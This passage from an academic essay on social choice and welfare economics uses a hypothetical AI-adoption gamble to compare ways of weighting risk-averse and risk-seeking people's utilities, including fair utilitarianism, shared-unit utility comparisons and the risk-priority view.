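| The same two, plus the ambitious project | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.16 |

The three original outcomes alone do not determine a frontier scale. Both people prefer the good future to the other two outcomes, so it is the only outcome on the frontier and there is no range to equalize.

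Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve. For public policy they recommend the full set of possible outcomes. Governments often decide on one proposal at a time, and a fixed set keeps their decisions consistent. A decision about AI is public policy, so on this advice we would need a list of every possible future, which the axioms do not provide. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who could adapt the context to each decision could justify almost anything, and a planner who could decide which futures count as possible would have much the same freedom.

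### Transfers to the poor

Fleurbaey and Zuber start from a view about inequality instead of equal ranges. They assume there is a poverty line such that moving money from someone above it to someone below it never makes society worse off, as long as both stay on their own side of the line and nothing is uncertain. This assumption and Harsanyi's conditions together fix the weights.

To see why, suppose that at the poverty line an extra dollar adds less to society's total if it goes to Maria than if it goes to Paul. If the slopes of their utility functions change smoothly, this remains true when Maria is slightly below the line and Paul slightly above it. A small transfer from Paul to Maria would then lower the total, which the assumption forbids. So an extra dollar at the line must count the same for everyone, and each person's weight must be

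aᵢ = 1/uᵢ′(z)

where z is the poverty line and uᵢ′(z) is the slope of the person's utility function there.

Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if two members of a society have different attitudes to risk, the society cannot both respect unanimous preferences about lotteries and approve of every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, wherever the line between rich and poor is drawn. Their weaker transfer principle also requires that nobody is risk-loving.

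They reach the same scale by another route, which applies even to people who love risk. They compare populations that differ in one member and in which consumption is always equal across people. They assume that replacing that member with someone more risk-averse makes society no better off, because risk aversion is a burden. They also assume a critical level of consumption. If everyone is at this level, adding another person at the same level makes society neither better nor worse.

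The critical level gives everyone the same utility at one point. If two people's utility curves had different slopes there, they would cross, and the more cautious person would have the higher utility on one side of the point. Society would then be better off with the more cautious person at those levels of consumption, which contradicts the assumption. The curves must therefore have the same slope at that point and touch without crossing. Everywhere else the more cautious person's curve is lower.

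This argument uses sure levels of consumption, at which nobody faces any risk. Risk may be a burden for cautious people, but that doesn't explain why they should count as worse off when there is none. The opposite assumption would not work either, since Fleurbaey and Zuber report that a social preference for more risk-averse populations is inconsistent with their other axioms.

Fleurbaey and Zuber's scale limits how badly cautious people can fare when society divides its resources. If there is enough for everyone to reach the poverty line, everyone does. On the 0 to 1 scale, the best division can give nearly everything to one person. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's example, everyone has an exponential utility function and one person is less risk-averse than the rest. If the others are nine times as risk-averse, and everyone is risk-averse enough, each gets about a ninth as much as that person. Even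 under fair utilitarianism, cautious people get less than others once everyone is above the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that this can look harsh if people are cautious because they are ill.

The theorem does not determine where the poverty line is. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow the resource to be a broader measure of well-being, so we can apply the rule to welfare in the AI gamble. With the line at the status quo, the threshold is 23%. If the line is instead halfway between the catastrophe and the status quo, at a welfare of −25, the slope there before any rescaling is 3 for the skeptic's utility function and 1 for the enthusiast's. Dividing by these slopes shrinks the skeptic's distance from catastrophe to good future from 202.3 to 67.4 and leaves the enthusiast's at 100. These distances are the weights in the average of the two thresholds, which rises to 34%, so society accepts more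 risk when the poverty line is lower.

### A shared unit

Luce and Raiffa (1957) remarked that we have no "outside thing" to compare the units of two people's utilities against. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose that this could be any well-defined way of improving a situation. They call utilities comparable if the improvement can be applied in larger or smaller amounts and t units of it always add t to everyone's utility. Money would work if each extra dollar raised everyone's utility by the same amount, but the unit doesn't have to be a physical good.

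Caradonna and Raines then apply Arrow's other conditions to a society that compares people's utilities only by their gains and losses in the shared unit. Such a society must add up the utilities. Earlier theorems reached a similar conclusion from the assumption that people's units are comparable. Caradonna and Raines explain what it would take for that assumption to be true.

For lotteries, a unit can be a shift of probability from some outcomes to others. We can write it as a list γ of changes in probability that add up to zero. Write ∇u for the list of a person's utilities for the outcomes, and γ·∇u for the sum we get by multiplying each change by the matching utility. If we start from lottery p and make t units of the shift, the person's expected utility becomes

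u(p + tγ) = u(p) + t(γ·∇u)

One unit adds γ·∇u. To make it add exactly 1, we divide the person's utility function by this number, so the person's weight is

1/(γ·∇u)

The less a person gains from the shift on the original scale, the larger their weight.

In the AI gamble, we can list the outcomes in the order catastrophe, status quo, good future. The enthusiast's utilities are (0, 0.5, 1) and the skeptic's are (0, 0.9, 1). If the unit shifts probability from the status quo to the good future, γ is (0, −1, 1). One unit adds 0.5 for the enthusiast and 0.1 for the skeptic, so their weights are 2 and 10, as on the equal-gain scale. If the unit shifts probability from the catastrophe to the good future, γ is (−1, 0, 1). It adds 1 for both, and we get relative utilitarianism. Other units give other thresholds:

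| Probability moves from | to | Enthusiast's weight | Skeptic's weight | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe | 2.22 | 20 | 14.0% |
| Status quo | Good future | 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Catastrophe | Good future | 1 | 1 | 30.0% |
| Catastrophe | Status quo | 2 | 1.11 | 35.7% |
| Gamble with a 60% chance of catastrophe | Status quo | 10 | 2 | 43.3% |

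Both people welcome every shift in the table, so each shift is a valid unit. In the top row, the skeptic barely prefers the gamble to the status quo, and this small gain gives the skeptic a large weight. If we raise the gamble's risk towards 10%, where the skeptic is indifferent, the skeptic's weight grows without limit and society's threshold approaches 10%. In the bottom row, if we lower the risk towards 50%, the enthusiast's weight grows without limit and the threshold approaches 50%. A suitable unit can therefore produce any threshold between 10% and 50%, the same range Harsanyi's theorem already allowed.

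A unit can also be a proportional change. We can multiply the probabilities of the status quo and the good future by the same factor and adjust the probability of catastrophe so that the total stays 1. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 for everyone, this multiplies each person's expected utility by that factor, so its logarithm changes by the same amount for everyone. Society then adds up the logarithms, which ranks gambles the same way as multiplying people's expected utilities. This rule is called the Nash product.

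The product for the AI gamble is (1 − p)², and for the status quo it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The threshold is therefore 32.9%. If we multiply the skeptic's utilities by five, both products are five times as large and the threshold stays the same, so we don't need to choose weights. The threshold also does not depend on better futures that are not on offer, but it does depend on the worst outcome. If we include a catastrophe with a welfare of −150, the threshold rises to 49%.

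The Nash product conflicts with independence, one of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose society can give the good future to one person and the catastrophe to the other. The product is zero whichever person society favours, but if society tosses a coin, each person has an expected utility of 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Society therefore prefers the coin toss to either of its possible results, which independence rules out. Some people would welcome this preference because the coin toss gives both people a fair chance, but anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to reject it.

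Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a population with sufficiently varied vNM preferences, these two kinds of unit and their mixtures are the only ones. They take this as support for adding vNM utilities or their logarithms, since most other ways of representing the same preferences have no common unit. They acknowledge that choosing among the units requires further economic or moral considerations, and that comparable utilities need not reflect what people feel.

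Requiring a shared unit still involves a judgment about people. Two versions of one person's utility function can share a unit only if they differ by a constant, so two people with identical preferences must gain equally from every change. This rules out any difference like the one between the two holidaymakers, who had the same preferences although the trips might matter far more to one of them.

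### What the axioms settle

The theorems settle some disagreements by showing which views are incompatible. Someone who wants society to satisfy the vNM axioms and respect unanimous preferences cannot use the Nash product, and cannot approve of every transfer from rich to poor if people's attitudes to risk differ. Someone who accepts the separability, invariance and anonymity axioms cannot use the equal-gain, equal-loss or variance scales.

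The choice between the range and variance scales depends on whether the outcomes between a person's best and worst should affect that person's weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord wanted a scale that takes account of those outcomes. Invariance requires the weight to stay the same when only the person's view of such an outcome changes. Neither theory gives supporters of the other much reason to change their minds.

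Other disagreements reappear in a different form. Those who disagree about whether to match people on their gains or on their losses will also disagree about which shift of probability should be the unit. Those who disagree about how much the skeptic's fear of catastrophe should count can have the same disagreement about the poverty line or the list of possible futures. In the AI gamble, these choices change the threshold by tens of percentage points.

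None of these theorems addresses whether the skeptic gives the status quo a utility of 0.9 because the skeptic dislikes risk or because the good future is only slightly better than the status quo.

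## Can strength of preference be measured apart from risk attitude?

We need more than choices among gambles to explain the skeptic's 0.9. Researchers have tried asking people directly how much better one sure outcome is than another, changing the theory of how people use probabilities, and making further assumptions about welfare.

### Asking about differences

We could ask the skeptic whether going from the catastrophe to the status quo is a greater improvement than going from the status quo to the good future. Economists call a ranking of such changes a difference order. If the ranking satisfies axioms like Alt's, a function can represent it, which decision theorists call a measurable value function. To find this function for money, an interviewer can ask for the midpoint in strength of preference between two amounts. In Fishburn's example, the midpoint between $0 and $100 is $40, so $40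 has a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interviewer then asks for the midpoints of the two halves, which have values of 0.25 and 0.75, and continues until there are enough points to draw a curve. Interviewers can also ask people to rate each outcome on a scale.

*Relative Risk Aversion* compares the midpoint with the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between the same two amounts. With Fishburn's certainty equivalent of $30, the person would give up $10 purely to avoid uncertainty. The difference can also be negative. Someone with a midpoint of $30 and a certainty equivalent of $40 likes uncertainty for its own sake, but still turns down fair bets because $40 is less than the coin flip's average payoff of $50.

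This method's weakness is that nobody can check the answers against what people do. We could connect them to choices by defining the greater improvement by 50:50 gambles, as Broome does, but we saw that this rules out any intrinsic risk attitude. According to *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, the definition would be legitimate if a person's comparisons of differences in one state of the world did not depend on what they would get in the others, but the vNM axioms do not imply this.

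We could also ask how much money a person would pay for each improvement. This works only if the value of money doesn't depend on the outcome, which is hard to believe when one outcome is a catastrophe. *Preference intensity measurement* (1989) attributes much of the sixty-year controversy over strength of preference to poor procedures, and proposes checking the differences in strength that people state against their choices among naturally occurring options. A gamble that a whole population faces only once offers few such choices.

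### Farmers and potato prices

The largest of these studies, Smidts's *Decision making under risk* (1990), concerned potato prices. It draws on three interviews with each of about 250 farmers over two consecutive years. Smidts measured the farmers' attitudes to risk with lotteries and with conjoint measurement, which infers preferences from judgments of options that combine several features. He measured strength of preference with midpoints and ratings.

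In 1997 Smidts published *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, an analysis of 253 farmers. Their utility and value functions differed significantly in both years of the study. The data clearly favoured an exponential relation between the two, as a constant intrinsic risk attitude predicts, over a straight line. More surprisingly, most of the farmers were intrinsically risk-seeking, yet nearly all were neutral or averse to risk in the price itself. For many of them, then, each further rise in price must have mattered much less than the one before, and a liking for risk must have offset part of the resulting caution. None of Dietrich's four explanations of a concave curve includes this combination.

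Individual farmers' scores were much less reliable than the group result. When Smidts repeated a measurement a year later, the correlations with the first year were only 0.19 to 0.45, and different methods of measuring the same attitude correlated at 0.15 to 0.49. Estimated stability was much higher, at 0.82 for risk attitude and 0.61 for strength of preference, in a statistical model that treated each attitude as a hidden variable behind two noisy measures. But removing the effect of risk attitude from one person's weight in a sum requires that person's own score, and a single interview gives a poor estimate of it.

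*An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (*Decision Analysis*, 2015) later studied a decision with several non-monetary objectives. Value and utility differed again, but an S-shaped curve linked them best of the five kinds tested. With such a curve, a person's attitude to risk in value switches between seeking and aversion as value rises, so no single ρ describes it.

### Moving risk attitude into the probabilities

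These comparisons require an accurate utility function, and the usual ways of measuring one assume that people maximize expected utility. If people don't, a measured difference between vNM utility and strength of preference may come from that assumption. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) reports that earlier researchers had found that different ways of measuring vNM utility disagreed with one another as much as vNM utility disagreed with strength of preference. *Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (Krzysztofowicz, 1983) was an early study of the subject, and by 1989 Krzysztofowicz and Koch were among those who suggested abandoning expected utility for this purpose.

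The main alternative is a family of rank-dependent theories, which for simple gambles with two possible gains includes prospect theory. A chance p of x, with the worse outcome y otherwise, has the value

π(p)U(x) + (1 − π(p))U(y)

where π turns probabilities into weights. Expected utility is the special case in which π(p) = p. In experiments, people typically give a probability of 1/3 a weight of about 1/3, but a probability of 2/3 a weight of only about 0.51. A person can therefore turn down a fair gamble even if U is a straight line. This is the approach that Dietrich associates with Wakker, and also with the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which U reflects welfare alone.

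Abdellaoui and colleagues tested whether U matches direct judgments. They interviewed 50 economics students in France and excluded three who gave erratic answers. Each student named an amount t₁ such that a 1/3 chance of t₁ francs, and otherwise 1,000, was exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000. Writing π for the weight of 1/3, this means that

π[U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1 − π)[U(2,000) − U(1,000)]

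The interviewers then put t₁ in place of the 5,000 and asked for t₂, and continued up to t₆. The right-hand side is the same each time, so every step adds the same utility, whatever weight the student gives to 1/3. Afterwards the students named amounts that were equally spaced in strength of preference, with the same first step. These were the average answers:

| Utility or value | From gambles (francs) | From direct judgments (francs) |
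|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 1/3 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 1/2 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 2/3 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the direct judgments are higher in every row where they could differ, and the gap reaches 12% by the last row. With 47 students, the test could have missed a modest liking for risk like that of the farmers.

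The experimenters also worried that the students had used the same rule of thumb in both tasks, so they asked 34 of them what sure amount would be as good as each of a new set of gambles. When the chance of the better prize was 1/3, the answers fitted the utility curve from the earlier gambles. For a gamble with a 2/3 chance of t₆ and otherwise 5,000 francs, the average answer was 13,329 francs, but expected utility and the earlier curve together imply about 18,000. An analyst who assumed expected utility would have concluded that these students were averse to risk in welfare. The gap disappeared when Abdellaoui and colleagues gave the 2/3 chance a weight of 0.51.

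So the same people can seem neutral to risk in welfare when the chance of the better prize is 1/3 and averse to it when the chance is 2/3. This is a reason for caution about the standard gamble, in which the skeptic's 0.9 is itself a probability. The evidence is limited because the money was hypothetical, the weight of 0.51 came from earlier experiments on other people, and comparisons for individual students gave no significant results. Some support comes from a 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder, cited by Abdellaoui and colleagues, which found a similar agreement for time spent with migraine, and from *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007), which reports that five ways of measuring utility gave inconsistent results under expected utility.

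Two of the three experiments found that utility and strength of preference differ, and the third found a difference only in one task and only under expected utility. The direction of the difference varied, since most of the farmers liked risk in welfare, while the students seemed to dislike it in the one task where expected utility failed. We therefore can't assume that vNM utilities generally exaggerate how much cautious people would lose.

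### What the weights cost

Rank-dependent theory offers another account of the skeptic. Suppose that welfare is −50 in the catastrophe, 0 in the status quo and +50 in the good future, and that U measures welfare, so the status quo is at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The skeptic is then indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe if π(0.9) = 0.5, meaning that a 90% chance of the good future gets a weight of only 0.5.

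As we saw, this skeptic violates the independence axiom. For example, suppose the skeptic's weighting function is π(p) = p^6.6, which gives 0.9 a weight of about 0.5. To value an option, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each step up in utility, multiplied by the weight of the chance of getting at least that far. Now we mix both the status quo and the gamble with an equal chance of the good future, which lowers the gamble's risk of catastrophe to 5%. The status quo mixture has a value of 0.5 + 0.5 × π(0.5), or about 0.51, and the gamble mixture has a value of π(0.95), or about 0.71. The skeptic was indifferent before we mixed in the good future and now clearly prefers the riskier option.

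Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not apply to this skeptic, so we would need a different reason to add up U across people. The formula doesn't show that U is welfare, either. Someone could give probabilities unusual weights and also be averse to risk in welfare, and then U would still combine welfare with a risk attitude. The students' direct judgments are evidence against this in their case, but we could get that evidence only by asking them.

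### Identifying welfare from the extremes of utility

Dietrich keeps expected utility and makes assumptions about welfare instead. If the attitude to risk in welfare is constant, we can turn the earlier formula for utility around:

W = ln(ρU + 1)/ρ

This leaves open the risk attitude ρ and the zero and unit of U. Dietrich settles them with two further assumptions. The first is that welfare has no upper or lower limit among the situations we consider, including purely theoretical ones. The second is that welfare is 0 and marginal welfare is 1 at some reference situation, such as a poverty line. We then set utility to 0 and its slope to 1 there too.

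Whether utility has a ceiling or a floor, and at what value, determines ρ. If utility approaches a ceiling as welfare rises without end but has no floor, the person is averse to risk in welfare, and ρ is −1 divided by the ceiling. If it has a floor but no ceiling, the person likes such risk, and ρ is −1 divided by the floor. If it has neither, the person is neutral. This method finds ρ from utility at the extremes of welfare, whereas the Arrow–Pratt measure uses the curvature of utility at a point.

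The most striking application is to constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption in economics. It means that if we double every payout in a gamble, the certainty equivalent doubles too. With x̄ for the reference income and η for the degree of risk aversion, utility is

U(x) = x̄[(x/x̄)^(1−η) − 1]/(1 − η)

or x̄ ln(x/x̄) if η is 1. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling of x̄/(η − 1). When η is below 1, it has a floor of −x̄/(1 − η). Either way ρ = (1 − η)/x̄, so ρU + 1 = (x/x̄)^(1−η), and

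W = ln[(x/x̄)^(1−η)]/ρ = x̄ ln(x/x̄)

The η cancels, so welfare is logarithmic in income for cautious and bold people alike, and η affects only their attitude to risk. Suppose the reference income is $20,000 and we offer several people a coin flip between $10,000 and $40,000. For all of them, $10,000 has a welfare of about −13,900 and $40,000 has a welfare of about +13,900, so the average is zero, the same as the welfare of a sure $20,000.

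| η | Sure income as good as the coin flip | ρ | Attitude to risk in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | 1/x̄ | Likes it |
| 0.5 | $22,500 | 0.5/x̄ | Likes it |
| 1 | $20,000 | 0 | Neutral |
| 2 | $16,000 | −1/x̄ | Averse |

The person with η = 0.5 has the square-root utility from earlier sections. This person turns down fair bets in money but, according to the theorem, likes risk in welfare, as most of the farmers did.

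The result also changes how much people's gains count. If we add vNM utilities that have the same slope at $20,000, an extra dollar at an income of $40,000 counts 0.71 for the person with η = 0.5 and 0.25 for the person with η = 2. If we add welfare instead, it counts 0.5 for both, because risk attitude no longer affects the weight.

### Is there a limit to welfare?

Constant relative risk aversion means that preferences between gambles don't change when every outcome is multiplied by the same factor, and a constant intrinsic risk attitude means that they don't change when the same amount is added to every level of welfare. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the two conditions match if welfare is logarithmic in income. But a constant intrinsic attitude alone doesn't require the logarithm. A person with square-root utility could also be one of Bernoulli's players, with welfare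 that follows the square root of income and a neutral attitude to risk in welfare. Dietrich's theorem excludes this explanation only because the square root stays above a lower bound as income approaches zero, so the choice between the two explanations depends on whether poverty can reduce welfare without limit.

Dietrich argues that welfare is unlimited by imagining a series of situations, each better than the last by the same amount. If the series never ends, welfare has no upper limit, and a similar series of ever worse situations shows that it has no lower limit. The argument works if an equally large improvement is always available, but someone who thinks welfare has a limit would deny that.

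The AI gamble shows how much depends on this. The three outcomes don't identify the skeptic's welfare, so we ask the skeptic to imagine better and better futures. Let q be the limit that the acceptable chance of catastrophe approaches, and p the threshold for the actual good future. As welfare grows without limit, the threshold of someone who is averse to risk in it approaches e^(−rL), where L is the loss from the catastrophe and r is −ρ. Setting this equal to q and solving for the gain from the good future gives

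gain/loss = ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/q)] / ln(1/q)

The skeptic's threshold p is 10%. These are the implied gains for different limits:

| Highest risk the skeptic would ever accept (q) | Gain from the good future, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|
| 10.1% | 1.97 |
| 11.1% | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 100%, if neutral to risk in welfare | 0.11 |

With this assumption, we can distinguish the two skeptics by their limits, which are 11.1% for the one who is averse to risk in welfare and 100% for the one who is neutral. But raising q from 10.1% to 15% cuts the implied gain from about twice the loss to about half of it, and q concerns futures that nobody can describe in any detail. The test fails if welfare has an upper bound, because a skeptic who is neutral to risk in welfare but could never gain more than 6.25 from any future would also stop at 11.1%.

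No finite set of choices can show whether utility has a ceiling. For practical use, Dietrich suggests fitting a standard family of utility functions to the data and then applying the theorem. The choice of family then determines what happens at extremes that nobody has observed, and some families include functions that the theorem does not cover. Abdellaoui and colleagues designed one such family, −exp(−zʳ/r), because it can combine several features that economists expect of attitudes to risk in money. When r is positive and the function is extended to all positive amounts of money, it has both a floor and a ceiling, so the theorem does not apply.

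### Other assumptions, other welfare

Dietrich also gives a reason to expect a constant intrinsic risk attitude. Suppose that people judge gambles by the changes in welfare they might bring, and that their ranking of final results doesn't depend on where they start. A person who refuses an even chance of gaining or losing one unit of welfare must then refuse it at every level of welfare. Dietrich finds this plausible if caution is a stable character trait. The farmers' exponential curves fit a constant attitude, but the S-shaped curve from the 2015 experiment does not.

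A more general version of the theorem allows the attitude to be constant in some transformation of welfare. For example, we can assume that welfare is always positive, has no upper limit, and that people have a constant attitude to proportional changes in it. We can also set welfare at the reference income to x̄, and keep marginal welfare there at 1. For a person with constant relative risk aversion, the general formula then gives

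W = x̄[(x/x̄)^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)) = x

η cancels again, but welfare now equals income, so the same choices that previously implied a logarithmic welfare function now imply a linear one. Someone who maximizes total welfare would favour moving money from rich to poor if welfare were logarithmic in income, but would be indifferent if it were linear.

Dietrich replies that the original assumptions are better if equal differences in W are meant to represent equal improvements. The alternative would require a person's attitude to gaining or losing a given amount of welfare to change with their level of welfare in a particular way, which he considers implausible. He presents this as a conjecture, with an informal argument. The conjecture is reasonable, but it relies on knowing what an equal improvement is, and direct judgments are the most obvious source of that knowledge. Such judgments could also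 be used to test the logarithm, which implies that equal improvements multiply a person's income by equal factors.

### The unit across people

If we drop the assumption about the reference situation, we can still compare the sizes of a person's gains and losses, and say, for example, that the skeptic would gain as much from the good future as they would lose in the catastrophe. That would still be true if we multiplied all the skeptic's welfare by ten, so the unit of welfare is as arbitrary as the unit of vNM utility.

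The reference situation fixes the unit by making marginal welfare equal for everyone at one point. This is only a choice of scale for a single person, but with several people it is a claim about how they compare, and Dietrich acknowledges that choices among gambles are no evidence for it. His first defence is that people may be alike in extreme misery, when basic needs matter more than tastes. His second is that we may want to treat people as alike there, for the egalitarian reasons that Fleurbaey and Zuber give. He grants that the first defence is weak if a situation is only an amount of wealth, because two people with the same wealth can differ in health and much else. If we knew how people compare at the reference point, we could give each person their own values there instead of equal ones.

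Suppose a disabled person needs twice as much income as another person to reach the same point of misery. If we double the disabled person's x̄ and keep marginal welfare at that point equal to 1, their welfare becomes 2x̄ ln(x/2x̄), and an extra dollar counts twice as much for them as for the other person at the same income. Whether it should count twice as much depends on how much a dollar matters to each of them at the point of misery.

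For the AI gamble, how much the choice of unit matters depends on how much the skeptic would gain. Suppose society adds up expected welfare. If the skeptic would gain or lose 50, like the enthusiast, society's threshold is 50% in any units. If the skeptic would lose 50 but gain only 5.6, the threshold is 16.7% when we match the two people's gains and 35.7% when we match their losses, as it was with vNM utilities.

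## Should a person's attitude to risk affect how much their welfare counts?

Suppose we had solved these measurement problems and knew that the enthusiast and the skeptic have the same welfare in every outcome (−50, 0 and +50, as before). They differ only in that the skeptic is averse to risk in welfare. When we decide for the two of them, we could ignore that aversion, take it into account only in choices that involve risk, or let it affect how much each person's gains and losses count in every choice, even those without risk.

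Taking it into account only when something is at risk sounds like the sensible compromise, but it is hard to do consistently.

### Three principles that conflict

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, look for a way to compare how well off people are when they may differ both in what they face and in their attitudes to risk. They would like it to satisfy three principles:

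- Irrelevance of risk attitudes without risk: if two people rank sure outcomes in the same way, they are equally well off in the same sure outcome.
- Statewise dominance: if one person would be at least as well off as another however things turn out, the first person's prospect is at least as good as the second's.
- Respect for preferences: one prospect is at least as good as another for a given person exactly when it gives that person at least as much expected vNM utility.

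The first principle describes how economists usually work, since they rarely ask about people's attitudes to risk when they study a problem without risk. The third principle is a Pareto principle for a single person, so the usual objections about inequality between people don't apply.

But no way of comparing people satisfies all three. We can see why from an AI gamble with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

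1. The enthusiast and the skeptic rank the three sure outcomes in the same way. By the first principle, they are equally well off in the catastrophe, under the status quo and in the good future.
2. The gamble leads to either the catastrophe or the good future, and the two people are equally well off in both. By statewise dominance, the gamble is exactly as good for the enthusiast as for the skeptic.
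3. The skeptic is indifferent between this gamble and the status quo, so by the third principle they are equally good for the skeptic.
4. The gamble must then be exactly as good as the status quo for the enthusiast too. But the enthusiast strictly prefers the gamble, so the third principle says that it is better.

The first two principles already imply that risk attitudes never matter, so the proof relies very little on the third. If a person's attitude to risk makes no difference to how well off they are in any possible outcome, then by statewise dominance it also makes no difference before the outcome is known.

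Fleurbaey and Zuber prove a similar theorem for whole societies. It uses a Pareto principle that applies only when no possible outcome would leave some people better off than others. Our AI gamble meets this condition, so we can't avoid the conflict by objecting to inequality.

### Giving up one principle

If we give up statewise dominance, only one method satisfies the other two principles. We find the sure outcome that each person considers exactly as good as their prospect, and compare those outcomes without regard to risk attitudes.

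Fleurbaey and Zuber show how this method can go wrong. One person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 40,000, and another has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The first has square-root utility, so their prospect is as good as a sure 22,500. The second is risk-neutral, so their prospect is as good as a sure 23,000. The method ranks the second person as better off, although the first will have more money whichever state occurs.

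This can lead to plans that we know we will abandon. Suppose an education program would make the next generation less risk-averse, at their own expense. If the program raised their certainty equivalents, we would plan to carry it out. But it would leave them with less whatever the outcome, so once we learned the outcome, we would cancel it.

The second option is to stop respecting risk attitudes and use one utility function for everyone who ranks sure outcomes the same way. Adding expected welfare, for example, would mean accepting an AI gamble with a 49% chance of catastrophe even in a society of skeptics who would all refuse any chance above 10%. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this disrespectful unless we have a reason to distrust people's attitudes. One reason they suggest is that some people may be cautious only because they think about threats where others think about opportunities.

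The third option is to let risk attitudes count even when there is no risk, as fair utilitarianism does by treating risk aversion as a burden. Fleurbaey and Zuber find the second and third options reasonable and the first the least appealing.

### Priority for the cautious

In *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (2024), the philosopher Pietro Cibinel arrives at a related conflict by asking whether we can respect people's choices about risk if welfare is all that matters. Cibinel describes two patients with a moderate illness, each at a welfare of 0. One medicine will fully cure one of them, raising that person to 10, and leave the other ill, with each patient equally likely to be the one cured. A second medicine will raise both to 5 for certain.

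If both patients like risk, they prefer the first medicine, and if both are averse to it, they prefer the second. Suppose we respect their shared preference in each case. The first medicine always leaves one patient at 10 and the other at 0, and this result seems equally good whichever patient is at 10. So it must be better than having both at 5 if the patients like risk, and worse if they are averse to it. The welfare levels are the same in both cases, so something besides welfare must affect how good the result is.

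The risk-priority view accepts this conclusion. Cibinel defends it in *The Risk-Priority View*, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists as forthcoming in *Economics and Philosophy*. The view takes Harsanyi's sum of vNM utilities as the measure of how good an outcome is, but accepts Sen and Weymark's point that those utilities need not measure welfare. Instead, a person's vNM utility function shows how much moral importance each level of that person's welfare has. If the people in an outcome have welfare levels w₁, …, wₙ, its value is

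U₁(w₁) + … + Uₙ(wₙ)

where Uᵢ reflects person i's attitude to risk in welfare.

If everyone were equally averse to such risk, this would be a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Dietrich notes the irony that Harsanyi, a committed utilitarian, would then be a prioritarian in effect. Ordinary prioritarians apply the same curve to everyone, but on the risk-priority view the curve varies with the person's risk attitude.

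To prevent favoritism, Cibinel adds an anonymity axiom. Suppose that Cam is risk-averse, Dale likes risk, and it would be an improvement to give Dale a gain and Cam a loss. The axiom requires that if the two swapped risk attitudes, it would be an improvement to give Cam the same gain and Dale the same loss. Together with the Pareto principle and expected utility, the axiom implies that everyone with the same risk attitude has the same curve.

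The axiom does not determine how the curve for one attitude compares with the curve for another. In the AI gamble it requires us to treat all skeptics alike, but the pair's threshold could still be anywhere between 10% and 50%. Cibinel offers one possible scale, which uses two reference levels of welfare, a lower one where people are moderately badly off and a higher one where they are moderately well off. An extra unit of welfare counts equally for risk-averse and risk-neutral people at the lower level, and equally for risk-loving and risk-neutral people at the higher level. Risk-averse people then have priority below the lower level, risk-neutral people between the two levels, and risk-loving people above the higher level.

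The risk-priority view gives the enthusiast and the skeptic the same weights as fair utilitarianism with its poverty line at the lower level. If that level is −25, the threshold is again 34%. But the weights mean different things in the two theories. Under fair utilitarianism, the skeptic counts as worse off than the enthusiast in the catastrophe, whereas on the risk-priority view they are equally badly off but the skeptic's suffering is morally worse.

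### Alda and Bruno

Cibinel tests the view on Alda, who likes risk in welfare, and Bruno, who is averse to it. If both are slightly below the lower reference level and we can raise only one of them to it, the scale implies that we should help Bruno. If both are at the higher level and we can raise only one of them further, it implies that we should help Alda. In both cases, neither has gambled or knows that anyone is about to help, and we know exactly what our choice will do.

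Cibinel's first defence appeals to what we could justify to each person. If a risky policy that Alda wanted leaves her badly off, we can point out that we followed her wishes, whereas Bruno has a complaint if he ends up badly off because of a risky policy he opposed. To extend this to choices without risk, Cibinel asks which general rule the two would accept before knowing which case will arise, if both cases are equally likely.

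Suppose each case involves a gain of Δ, and call the lower and higher reference levels L and G. Under an equal-treatment rule, a coin toss decides whom to help. Under a priority rule, Bruno gets the help in the bad case and Alda gets it in the good case. These are their chances of each level of welfare:

| Rule | L − Δ | L | G | G + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, for either person | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
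| Priority, for Alda | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Priority, for Bruno | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Expected welfare is the same in every row. Alda and Bruno both prefer the priority rule, Alda because it gives her more risk and Bruno because it gives him less. If the bad case arises, we can tell Alda that we are following a rule she would have chosen.

This is a good argument for the priority rule when both cases are about equally likely. But if the bad case has a 90% chance, the priority rule lowers Alda's expected welfare by 0.4Δ, and she may well reject it. Choosing a rule is also a choice between gambles, so we could adopt the priority rule simply because both people prefer it. To conclude that Bruno's gain is worth more in the bad case considered alone, we also have to accept Cibinel's claim that a ranking of outcomes is just a general rule for acting in every circumstance.

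The second defence concerns responsibility. Many philosophers follow Ronald Dworkin in distinguishing between bad luck from a gamble a person chose and bad luck the person could not have avoided. Cibinel thinks we can't draw this line sharply. Suppose a storm is coming, and Alda and Bruno each have a 50% chance of being struck by lightning if they stay at home. Bruno stays at home, while Alda goes surfing, which raises her chance to 75%. Lightning strikes both of them, and we can treat only one. Cibinel would treat Bruno because Alda chose the greater risk, even if we learned that the lightning would have struck her at home too.

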